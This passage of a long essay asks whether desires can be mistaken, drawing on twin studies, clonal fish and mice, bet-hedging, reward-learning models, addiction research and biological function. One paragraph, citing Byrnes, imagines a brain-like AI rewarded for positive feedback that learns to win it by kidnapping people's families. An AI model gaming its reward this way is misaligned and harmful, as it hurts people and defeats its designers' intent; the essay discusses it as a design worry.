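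Tooby and Cosmides think that most of these differences neither help nor harm reproduction, although the word "lesions" makes them sound like damage. Even small differences can affect a person's priorities. Two people may both enjoy danger and the company of babies, but a slight difference in the strength of either feeling could decide which of them starts a family and which goes to the Himalayas, even though both have every part of the design.

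### Selection that preserves differences

Other researchers think selection itself maintains many of the differences. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality*, compared three explanations of why people differ genetically in personality. The differences might be neutral, with no effect on reproduction. Harmful mutations might keep arising about as fast as selection removes them. Or balancing selection might keep several variants in a population because none is best in all circumstances. They judged neutrality largely irrelevant and thought mutations best explained differences in intelligence. For most personality traits, Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, found the evidence consistent with balancing selection, probably helped by people's tendency to seek out surroundings that suit them.

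A standard model of balancing selection concerns fighting over food. An animal that attacks wins food at little risk when most others back down, while one that backs down avoids injury when most others attack. Each type does better when it is rare, so both can persist indefinitely.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that this happens. Their argument rules out only that different people inherit different complex mechanisms. A difference that depends on one gene, or a difference of degree in a mechanism everyone has, can survive the reshuffling of genes. The dispute is over how common such useful differences are, and Tooby and Cosmides expected them to be the smallest group.

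If Penke and his colleagues are right, selection never favored one level of caution over all others, so unusual caution is not an error. But their evidence is about personality, and a cautious person and a bold one could still want the same things.

### Twin studies of values

Researchers estimate how much genes account for differences in values by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

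In the simplest version of the method, heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. Suppose that identical twins' scores on some value correlate at 0.4 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.25. Genes then account for 2 × (0.4 − 0.25), or 30 per cent, of the variation. Shared upbringing accounts for the rest of the identical twins' resemblance, which is 10 per cent of the variation. The remaining 60 per cent comes from whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ. The calculation assumes, among other things, that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

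Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. This range slightly overstates genetic influence because it leaves out estimates too low or too uncertain to reach significance. Shared upbringing generally had weaker effects, and for every value, genes and shared upbringing together left some of the variation unexplained.

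Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, studied one of the youngest samples, 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Each child was shown 20 cartoons of a character doing things such as helping others, and sorted them by how important they were in the child's own life.

| Group of values | Genes | Shared upbringing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about others' welfare | 29% | 0% | 71% |
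| Status and success | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Tradition, security and conformity | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Independence and novelty | 0% | 19% | 81% |

Only 62 of the pairs were identical, so the zeros are not good evidence that upbringing has no effect. Upbringing seems to affect religious values a lot. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which shared upbringing explained 44 per cent of the variation in adolescence and 37 per cent in young adulthood. It also seems to affect political attitudes, which are related to values but not the same thing. According to *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), only the shared environment was important in explaining how people's social ideology changed.

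*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) studied a larger sample of 399 pairs of German twins, aged 7 to 11, and their parents. It found that children resembled their parents mainly because of shared genes. The remainder again accounted for the largest share of the differences.

Researchers usually call this remainder the "non-shared environment", but it includes everything left after subtracting the other influences, not just experience. It has at least three sources. One is private experience, such as a teacher or an illness that only one twin had. Another is chance in development, since genes do not specify the position of every cell in the brain. The third is measurement error. A child who ticks the wrong box, or is in a bad mood that day, will differ from her twin on paper without differing in her values.

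Measurement error could be a large part of this variation. The scales that Kandler and colleagues gave to children had an average reliability of about 0.71, which implies that roughly 29 per cent of the variation in scores came from something other than the value being measured. If a scale like that left a remainder of 65 per cent, nearly half of it might be measurement error.

Ana and Bea are identical twins who grew up together, so their difference belongs entirely to the remainder. We assume it is not a measurement error, since each has built her life around what she wants. It could still come from private experience or from chance, and twin studies cannot separate the two.

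### Genetically identical animals raised alike

With animals, researchers can come closer to removing differences in experience. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints, with notes, a 2013 study in which Freund and colleagues put 40 inbred, genetically almost identical female mice into one large enclosure for three months. Twenty antennas picked up signals from a tag in each mouse, which the researchers used to calculate how evenly the mouse spread its time over the territory. They called this measure roaming entropy.

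By the end of the experiment, the variance in the mice's roaming scores was 22 times what it had been in the first quarter. Part of this rise comes from the way roaming was measured, because the scores were running totals. Even if each mouse's habits had stayed the same, adding up four equal periods would have multiplied the variance by 16. But a follow-up with 38 mice, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, measured roaming in each period separately and also found that the differences grew. Some mice kept exploring widely for 12 weeks, while others gradually settled down.

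These mice lived in the same place but had different experiences, because each was part of the others' surroundings. Torquet, Marti and colleagues (2018), in *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, also saw inbred mice diverge while living in large groups, and attributed much of this to their social interactions.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) ruled out that explanation. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. They moved some fish into separate compartments on the day of birth, others after 7 days in a group of four, and others after 28 days. At seven weeks, they filmed each of the 94 surviving fish alone in an open tank on four occasions and measured how far it swam. Lasting differences between individuals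 accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in distance. The fish separated on the day of birth differed from one another as much as the others did.

The differences seem to start very early. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 mollies every three seconds during daylight for their first ten weeks of life. They already differed consistently in swimming speed on their first day, and the gaps widened as the fish grew. Perhaps small initial differences lead the fish to have slightly different experiences, which then widen the gaps.

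Variation that looks like chance can have a cause that no one has found yet. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. Half of the tanks received water carrying the scent of a predator. The scent made the fish slower on average and kept them nearer to shelter, but they still differed from one another as much as the fish in the other tanks did. Which mother a fish had explained about 66 per cent of the variation in swimming speed, but only 2 per cent of the variation in the use of shelter. The effect on speed was surprising because the mothers were clones that had lived in similar conditions, and how fast a mother swam did not predict how fast her daughters did. The mothers may have passed on different amounts of some hormone or nutrient. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but they had far fewer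 fish. Similarly, *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* (2026) reports that inbred mouse mothers naturally differ in how they care for their pups, and that the pups' behaviour varies accordingly.

Animals with the same genes, raised in conditions as similar as researchers can make them, still turn out differently, and nobody knows how much of this is pure chance. Swimming is very different from wanting children, but if genes and rearing don't determine how far a fish swims, they probably don't determine everything a person wants.

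### How random preferences can help a lineage

Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied something closer to desires in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*. They bred fruit flies from a single wild female and let 219 of them choose between a lit and a shaded half of a tube, 24 times each. On average the flies chose the light about a third of the time. Some chose it much more often than others, and the flies varied more than chance would explain if they all had the same preference. Another 41 flies chose where to rest on a strip that ran from 18°C to 30°C, and they also had individual preferences. Both kinds of preference largely persisted a day later.

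These flies were related but not clones, so genes might have explained their different preferences. To check, Kain and colleagues mated light-loving flies with each other and shade-loving flies with each other. Both sets of offspring had the same range of preferences as the original population. The estimated heritability was −0.026 (standard error 0.048), which is indistinguishable from zero. Ten generations of inbreeding did not narrow the range.

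Kain and colleagues suggest that the flies' preferences are a form of bet-hedging, in which one set of genes produces randomly varied offspring so that some will suit whatever conditions come. Some desert plants hedge in this way by varying when their seeds sprout. If all the seeds sprouted after the first rain, a drought could kill every one of them.

A simple calculation shows why this can be an advantage. Suppose that warm and cold years alternate and each animal lives for one year. An animal that prefers warmth leaves an average of 2 offspring in a warm year and 0.5 in a cold one. For an animal that prefers cold, these numbers are reversed. A lineage of warmth-lovers doubles in a warm year and halves in a cold one. Because growth multiplies from year to year, its long-run growth factor is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1. The lineage therefore doesn't grow in the long run, even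 though the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The same is true of a lineage of cold-lovers.

Now suppose that every parent produces equal numbers of each type, whatever its own preference. Each year, half of the animals leave 2 offspring and half leave 0.5, an average of 1.25, so the lineage grows by a quarter.

| Lineage of 100 animals | After a warm year | After a cold year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
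| All prefer warmth | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All prefer cold | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Half of each, and offspring inherit the preference | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Half of each, assigned at random in every generation | 125 | 156 | 931 |

The third row shows that variety alone is not enough. When offspring inherit their parents' preference, a warm year leaves 100 warmth-lovers and only 25 cold-lovers, just in time for the cold. The random lineage does better because it starts every year evenly split. (Strictly, random assignment gives an exact half only on average, which matters little in a large population.)

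Bet-hedging is not always the best strategy. An animal that could change its preference to suit the weather would leave 2 offspring every year and beat all four lineages. A single intermediate type would match the hedgers if it left 1.25 offspring in both kinds of year. Randomness is an advantage when organisms cannot adjust in time and no intermediate type does as well.

The evidence for a benefit to the flies is modest. Kain and colleagues simulated a breeding season in Boston, where flies live through several generations between spring and autumn. A cool spring favours flies that seek warmth, because their young develop faster, and the hot summer then favours the opposite preference. Flies with random preferences ended the season about 2 per cent more numerous than flies that inherited their mother's. In a version with actual weather records and cloud cover, the advantage was around 0.2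 per cent for 2007 to 2010. Flies with random preferences did better in 68 per cent of 3,000 simulated seasons. These results make bet-hedging a plausible but unproven explanation of the flies' variety, and they are not evidence that human brains hedge in the same way. Bierbach and colleagues mention bet-hedging as one possible reason for the individuality of their fish, and developmental noise as another.

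### Noise and error

Even the possibility of bet-hedging is a problem for the argument from similarity, because machinery that includes a random process can work properly and still give different outputs. Two calculators of the same make can show different numbers when someone presses the random-number key, and neither is broken. Two flies of the same stock with opposite tastes may likewise both be working properly.

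Noise is a random influence on how something turns out, while an error is a result that fails to meet some standard. Noise often leads to error. Tooby and Cosmides count astigmatism among the results of random genetic variation, and an astigmatic eye is defective because it blurs what it should show clearly. But noise may also be harmless or useful, and errors can occur without it. If a factory miswired the plus key the same way in every calculator, they would all give the same wrong sum.

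We can't tell whether a preference is mistaken just from knowing that chance produced it. A fly that prefers the cold but hatches in a warm year will probably leave few offspring, yet the process that gave it this preference may be what keeps its lineage going. Whether the preference is mistaken depends on which standard we use and whether we apply it to the single fly or to the lineage.

If Ana believed that a mountain was over 8,000 metres high, and then learned that a random event in her brain had put the idea there, she should stop relying on it, because a random event is no guide to a mountain's height. A defender of the argument from similarity might say that chance also undermines a desire, even if it doesn't make the desire false. Suppose Ana learned that she wants children only because of a random event in the growth of her brain, and that she could just as easily have wanted mountains.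 This would give her the same reason for doubt only if there were something her desire was supposed to get right.

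## Can reward learning show which desires are mistaken?

A desire might be mistaken about reward, the signal that strengthens whatever led to it. People learn what to pursue partly from reward, and they can overestimate how much reward something will bring. If the strength of a desire depends on such an estimate, the desire can be wrong in the same way as a forecast.

### How reward learning works

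Over the past half-century, psychologists and computer scientists have developed a theory of this process called reinforcement learning. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe it as a cycle in which a learner observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. The theory represents this reward as a single number. Over many cycles, the learner learns to estimate how much reward a situation or action will bring. This estimate is the learned value of that situation or action.

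Let V be the learned value of something and r the reward it actually brings. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner expected and negative when they turn out worse. The simplest version of the theory has the learner update its estimate like this:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means "becomes". The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. At 0 the estimate never changes, and at 1 it always equals the latest reward.

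Suppose that Ana and Bea work for the same company and both want to be promoted. Ana's learned value for a promotion is 8, but each promotion she gets brings a reward of only 3. If α is 0.5, her estimate changes as follows:

| Promotion | Estimate before | Reward | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | −5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 3 | −1.25 | 3.625 |

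Each promotion halves the remaining gap, so after ten promotions her estimate would be about 3.005. Bea also starts at 8, but her promotions bring a reward of 8, so her prediction error is zero and her estimate stays at 8.

The twins began with the same desire, equally strong in both, and by this standard Ana's was mistaken and Bea's was accurate. This is a real kind of error, and experience can correct it, but correcting it makes the twins' desires less alike. Reward learning makes people's values more alike only if they find the same things rewarding.

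The same things probably don't reward everyone equally. In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) traces all desires back to innate drives, such as the drives to eat, avoid pain and be liked or admired. He thinks that almost everyone has the same drives but that their relative strengths vary a good deal between people. If Bea's drive to be admired is stronger than Ana's, a promotion could reward her more than Ana, even if neither twin's drive is faulty.

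Some errors also escape correction, because a learner who avoids something gets no new evidence about it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of someone who is afraid of snakes and turns down trips to the zoo. They may then become anxious about any situation in which someone might invite them to a zoo. The negative value has spread from the snakes to the situations that lead to them, and because the person stays away, they never have a pleasant visit that could raise their estimate of the zoo's value.

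### Could this be an error in a basic desire?

Ana may want the promotion for its own sake, in which case Hume may not be able to treat her desire like the one in the petrol case, which depends on a false belief. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that sum up situations in which people have received rewards, and that people then value those situations for their own sake. On this account, the number 8 belongs to the promotion itself, and Ana doesn't need to believe that it will lead to anything else.

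A defender of Hume can fairly reply that an estimate is a judgement, whichever part of the brain makes it, and that the fault still lies in the judgement rather than the desire. But if the strength of most desires depends on such estimates, ordinary wanting involves much more judgement than Hume's comparison with thirst suggests.

Two theories of desire disagree about whether the estimate is part of the desire. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder set out the reward theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024), they hold that to want something for its own sake is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. One of their examples is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. When he takes a correct step, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step. The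 smile counts as a reward because it produces this learning, so Juan wants the smile or the approval it signifies.

On this theory, a basic desire cannot be mistaken about reward. The reward system's response to the smile when it arrives is what makes the smile rewarding, so the response is not an estimate that could be wrong. People can still be mistaken about what they want. Pober imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that Homer did not want a Milky Way at all. He wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it, as in the petrol case.

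Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and was disappointed. His main argument is that desires cause people to act, so they must be active before people get what they want. The response to a reward comes only when the reward arrives, but a prediction of reward comes early enough to cause action.

Pober illustrates this with an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the dopamine system in their brains became more active when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, it became active when the light blinked and no longer responded to the juice. By then the monkeys expected the juice, so its prediction error was zero, while the light let them predict that juice was coming. Pober concludes that wanting something means the reward system predicts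 it will be rewarding.

If Pober is right, a basic desire contains a prediction, and the prediction can be false. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this view and rejected it because desires, unlike predictions, are neither true nor false. Pober answers that a desire can have the same content as a prediction but a different direction of fit, because direction of fit concerns what a person should do with a state of mind, not what the state represents.

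This explains why someone who wants sunshine need not stop wanting it when it rains. But the prediction that matters for mistaken desires is that sunshine will be rewarding, and it seems this prediction should be revised if sunshine turns out not to be rewarding. The reward system does this by lowering its estimate of the reward. So Pober's theory offers a clearer sense in which a basic desire can be mistaken than any other view so far, although he does not use it for that purpose.

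The two theories also disagree about addiction. On both, an addict's reward system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug brings. Arpaly and Schroeder count the excess as a motive added to the desire from outside, and conclude that addicts deserve less blame for acting on it. On Pober's theory, the excess is part of the desire itself, which is too strong for the reward the drug brings, so this reason for blaming addicts less does not apply.

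### Reward as evidence about values

People often say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally, as reports of a false belief about one's own values. Facts about the outside world do not seem to settle what anyone should aim at, so evidence against such a belief would have to come from somewhere else, and they suggest that it comes from reward. On their view, a person's values are different from their rewards, but people learn about their values from rewards much as they learn about the weather by looking outside.

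Their example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone tries it, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then she learns what it is, pictures herself eating squirming larvae, and thinks less of it. Next she hears that it is very healthy and thinks better of it, although she feels no new pleasure. Finally she reflects that people are disgusted by the thought of any insect in their mouth. She decides that her disgust is weak evidence of whether she values escamoles, and partly reverses the drop in her opinion.

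In the last step, one cause explains away the evidence for another. Suppose that either an automatic reflex or a real dislike of the dish would make her feel disgust, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being present. Once she feels disgust, at least one must be present, and the chance that she really dislikes the dish rises to two in three. If she then learns that she has the reflex, the chance falls back to one in two, so her disgust is no longer evidence about her values.

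Unlike the simple update rule, in which every reward counts, this account allows a person to treat some rewards as misleading. It also allows them to be wrong about their values without the values themselves being wrong. On this account, Ana had always valued promotion at about 3, even when she thought she valued it at 8.

Readers objected that this way of talking assumes there is something for Ana to find out. When someone learns about a mountain's height, the mountain has a height, and their estimates should approach it. One reader said that a teenager who outgrows an ideal is changing, like wine maturing in a barrel, rather than discovering what they had always valued. Another asked whether desires approach some fixed set of values as people learn and reflect. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they claim only that the brain works as though such values existed, which leaves open whether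 they do.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a follow-up paper, takes this up. Harry Potter does not exist, but there are still facts about him because the books and films describe a consistent character. The paper argues that a person similarly has values to the extent that some consistent set of values would account for the person's rewards. It accepts that this is an empirical claim and could be false. If growing older or having a child changes someone's rewards for years, the paper says that the person's values have changed. It treats the rush from a drug differently. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the television is broken, not that half of Harry has turned blue. People can likewise conclude that the drug is interfering with their rewards.

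It is hard to say what makes one a change and the other interference. A commenter pointed out that some people say a drug is wonderful and that they want more of it. Someone who enjoys singing but finds it meaningless when ill could say that the illness distorts her rewards, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both descriptions fit all the rewards she has ever received. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth and Lorell accepted that two people with much the same rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because their brains started from different assumptions. They also accepted that further evidence might never settle the difference. If so, reward cannot always show which of them is mistaken.

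Byrnes, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, doubts that reflection would bring everyone to the same values. He points out that people's drives differ in strength, and that people also come to like some ways of reasoning more than others, which changes how they reason next. The order in which they consider things could therefore affect which values they reach, or they might keep returning to the same views without settling.

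### Wanting without enjoying

A desire can fail to match reward in practice as well as in theory. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call wanting something that one will not like "miswanting". In a 1998 study they published with colleagues, junior academics expected to be much happier in the years after getting tenure, a permanent post, than after being denied it. Academics who had already been through the decision were about equally happy either way. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the questions in such studies exaggerate the mistake, because people predict how they will feel about the event but later report how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert disputed this, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

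A forecast like this may be an ordinary false belief about what will bring happiness. Research on dopamine shows a deeper split, between wanting a reward and liking it. In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards, and many researchers still believed it years later. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how their experiments on rats changed their minds. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste separately from whether it seeks more.

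In some of these rats, a toxin destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the brain areas that matter most for motivation. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but they showed the normal signs of liking a sweet solution when researchers put it in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without liking it more. Later studies found a similar pattern in people. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, still give milkshakes normal ratings.

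People can work for a reward that they don't notice. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried each equally.

Robinson and Berridge use this split to explain addiction. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more sensitive for months or years. Cues such as the sight of the drug then trigger intense bursts of wanting, even in someone who no longer expects to enjoy it and sincerely wishes to quit. By a standard of pleasure, this wanting is clearly mistaken.

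But such an urge may not be a mistaken value. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) explains that Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish these urges from ordinary desires for a goal that a person can state. An addict who hates her craving may have no stable basic desire for the drug. The split between wanting and reward may also be unusual. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and many of the exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine, including by addictive drugs. So this evidence shows that wanting can go wrong but gives little reason to think it has in Ana or Bea.

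### Redish's model of addiction

In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs break the update rule itself. An ordinary reward produces no prediction error once the learner fully expects it, so its learned value stops rising. Cocaine raises dopamine directly. In Redish's model, this adds a surge, D, that no expectation can cancel, and the prediction error after a dose never falls below D. In simplified form:

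V ← V + α × max(r − V + D, D)

Suppose a drug brings a reward of 3, the user's estimate is already 3, D is 1 and α is 0.5. The estimate would stay at 3 without the surge, but the surge adds 0.5 with every dose. The estimate is therefore 3.5 after one dose, 4 after two and 53 after a hundred, although the reward is still 3. Of all the cases in the debate, this one most resembles the misfiring calculator, because the learning process has failed and V no longer estimates r.

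Later evidence counts against the simplest form of the model. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always produces a signal of surprise, an animal given cocaine instead of food should still learn about the light. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that rats given cocaine learned little about the added cue, as they would with an ordinary reward. A value that rises with every dose also fits badly with what happens to most users. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

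### Where does reward come from?

The update rule compares an estimate with a reward, but it does not explain why anything is rewarding. A video game's program awards points, and a laboratory experimenter decides which lever delivers juice. Juechems and Summerfield observe that in nature, nothing outside the animal assigns rewards. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to determine how good they are. They call this the reward paradox.

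This matters because a standard of error is most useful when it is independent of what it judges. Whether it is raining doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but Ana's reward of 3 comes from the same brain as her estimate of 8. The reward is still partly independent of the estimate, because evolution built some of the machinery that turns sensations into rewards. But this machinery can't account for the whole reward, since a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous about an exam or to a committed vegetarian.

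Juechems and Summerfield prefer an older idea, that animals try to stay near certain target states, or setpoints. A reward is then whatever brings the animal closer to its targets. Suppose an animal's targets for food and water are both 10, and it has 8 units of food and 4 of water. Its distance from the target is √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3. Two units of water would reduce the distance to about 4.5, a reward of about 1.9. Two units of food would reduce it only to 6, a reward of about 0.3. Water is worth more to the animal because it is thirsty, and nothing outside the animal has to assign the rewards.

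They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things such as money, moral worth and professional status. This would explain why people work so hard to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when finishing is the only apparent reward. It also makes reward a poor test of such goals. If Bea has a setpoint for climbing, reaching a summit rewards her because she has that goal. Her reward can show that a particular mountain was a disappointing way to pursue the goal, but it can't show whether the goal itself was right, since a twin with a setpoint for children would find her own goal confirmed just as easily.

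In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues more generally that an account of a person's values is incomplete if it identifies them with either the rewards of outcomes or the expected value of actions.

### When the reward stops

Suppose that praise from a teacher taught Ana to love playing the piano. The teacher has died and nobody praises her playing now, but she still wants to play. She might enjoy the music, in which case playing still brings a reward. The case is harder if playing no longer brings her any reward. The value she has learned to place on playing is then higher than the reward she gets, and the update rule would lower that value a little each time she played.

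If Ana's desire to play is a forecast of reward, it is out of date, like the expectation of someone walking to a bakery that has closed. But unlike that person, who thinks the bakery is open, Ana knows that no praise is coming and still wants to play. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she no longer has a basic desire to play, so there is no basic desire that could be mistaken. On Pober's theory, she has one until the prediction fades, and the prediction is inaccurate. Neither theory implies that she ought to stop.

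Rewards can also stop when the desire was not mistaken. A monkey that has drunk enough gets no reward from more juice, but it was not mistaken to want juice when it was thirsty. Depression can make once enjoyable things unpleasant. If a depressed mother gets no reward from seeing her children, most people would conclude that something was wrong with her rewards, not that her love for her children had been an error.

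Some desires may last because the brain stops updating them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, although he has never met an alien and nobody would ever find out or punish him. His explanation is that people learn compassion from being with other people, and that the brain largely stops revising what it has learned when nobody is there. In the update rule, this means α is zero whenever other people are absent. If α never fell to zero, people might gradually learn that they aren't punished for harming absent friends. By the reward standard, that would seem to be an improvement in accuracy, which is a good reason to doubt the standard.

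### Can rewards themselves be wrong?

Byrnes writes mainly about artificial intelligence that would learn in a brain-like way, and he worries that its motivations could come to fit its rewards too well. Suppose that designers want such a system to be helpful, so they reward it whenever people give it positive feedback. With enough learning, it might discover that it can get positive feedback by kidnapping people's families. Its learned values would contain no mistake by the reward standard, because kidnapping really would bring more reward, but its designers would still say that it wanted the wrong thing. Byrnes thinks that limiting the learning before this happens has its own dangers, because the system's desires would then depend on what it happened to learn early and might extend in strange ways to new situations.

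People protect some of their desires from their own rewards. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. If he tried cigarettes, his brain would probably learn to want them, and a strict defender of the reward standard would have to say that this change was a correction. He also imagines a man who has spent years working to prevent nuclear war and is making steady progress. The man is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed and would stop working on it if he were content. He need not be wrong about how rewarding the bliss would be.

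To exclude rewards that come from drugs, illness or manipulation, a defender of the reward standard needs a way to tell misleading rewards from genuine ones. The update rule doesn't provide one, because it treats every r alike. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* (2015) quotes a proposal from biology, that drugs produce "a false signal of a fitness benefit". A signal can be false only if it is supposed to indicate something, and on this proposal reward is supposed to indicate that an action will help an organism pass on its genes.

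## Does evolutionary fitness show which desires are mistaken?

When people say what a thing is supposed to do, they usually mean what its designer intended, but nobody designed the brain or its reward signals. Natural selection might provide a standard instead, because it explains why organisms have the parts they do. A desire would then be mistaken if it failed to do what desires of its kind evolved to do.

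### Proper function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because the pumping, not the noise, kept their ancestors alive. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argued that pumping is therefore the heart's function. A trait's proper function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it defective.

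The same account could apply to the mind. If fear spread because frightened animals escaped danger, then its proper function is to get animals away from danger, and a brain that produces no fear of a charging bull has something wrong with it. This standard depends less on the person than reward does, because nothing Ana wants or enjoys now can change what selection favoured in the past. It also gives a reason to discount the reward from a drug, which comes without the food, mates or safety that reward evolved to lead animals to.

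### Malfunction and mismatch

Some mice eat until they are obese because a mutation leaves them short of leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite. This is a malfunction, because the mechanism that controls their appetite is broken. A person who lives above a bakery may also eat too much, although nothing in them is broken. The human taste for sugar evolved when sweet food was scarce and mostly came as fruit or honey, so people who liked it ate better. Biologists call this a mismatch, because the taste works as it always did but sugar is now cheap and everywhere.

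John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths distinguish four ways an organism can go wrong, as Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024) explain in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*. Two are malfunction and mismatch. In the third, an organism meets hard conditions that its ancestors also sometimes met, like a plant in poor soil. In the fourth, it prepares for something that doesn't happen, like a water flea that grows protective parts after its predators have become rare. Only malfunction resembles the misfiring calculator. In the other three cases, the organism does what selection equipped it to do and still fares badly.

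The philosopher Justin Garson holds that a trait malfunctions only if it could not do its job even in the environment where it evolved. By that definition, a polar bear dying of heat in the Sahara is not malfunctioning, and neither is the person above the bakery. The fitness standard therefore has two versions. A desire could be mistaken because a mechanism is broken or because the desire lowers a person's fitness now, and only the second could make the taste for sugar a mistake. Even by that version, there may be little wrong with the taste for sugar, since heart disease usually comes after people have had their children.

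### Why organisms want stand-ins for fitness

If selection rewards only passing on genes, it may seem odd that people want sugar, sex and music instead. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about passing on their genes, which biologists measure as inclusive fitness. They would eat only because they had worked out that food leads to offspring. They would never use contraception. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too ill to be worth feeding.

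Yudkowsky thinks that such creatures are possible but that evolution was never likely to produce them. Animals had to find food long before any of them could reason that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and mate in spring. But a simple brain can learn which foods taste good. Selection therefore favoured rewards for things that were easy to recognise and usually led to offspring. When animals evolved the ability to plan ahead, they used it to get the same rewards. Sex with contraception is still enjoyable because the pleasure does not depend on whether sex will produce a child.

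Sweetness and sex are stand-ins for fitness. A stand-in can serve fitness better than a direct reward for fitness would, though Yudkowsky's explanation makes these seem like makeshift substitutes. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed this with simulated agents that learned from reward as they moved around a small grid. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners changed from one simulation to the next. An agent gained a unit of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

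Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to an agent's states and measured how much fitness each produced over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two states are equally useless for fitness, but the best rewards made being thirsty slightly worse. Every set of rewards that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was so large that relief from thirst became too rewarding, agents drank so much that they had too little time to eat.

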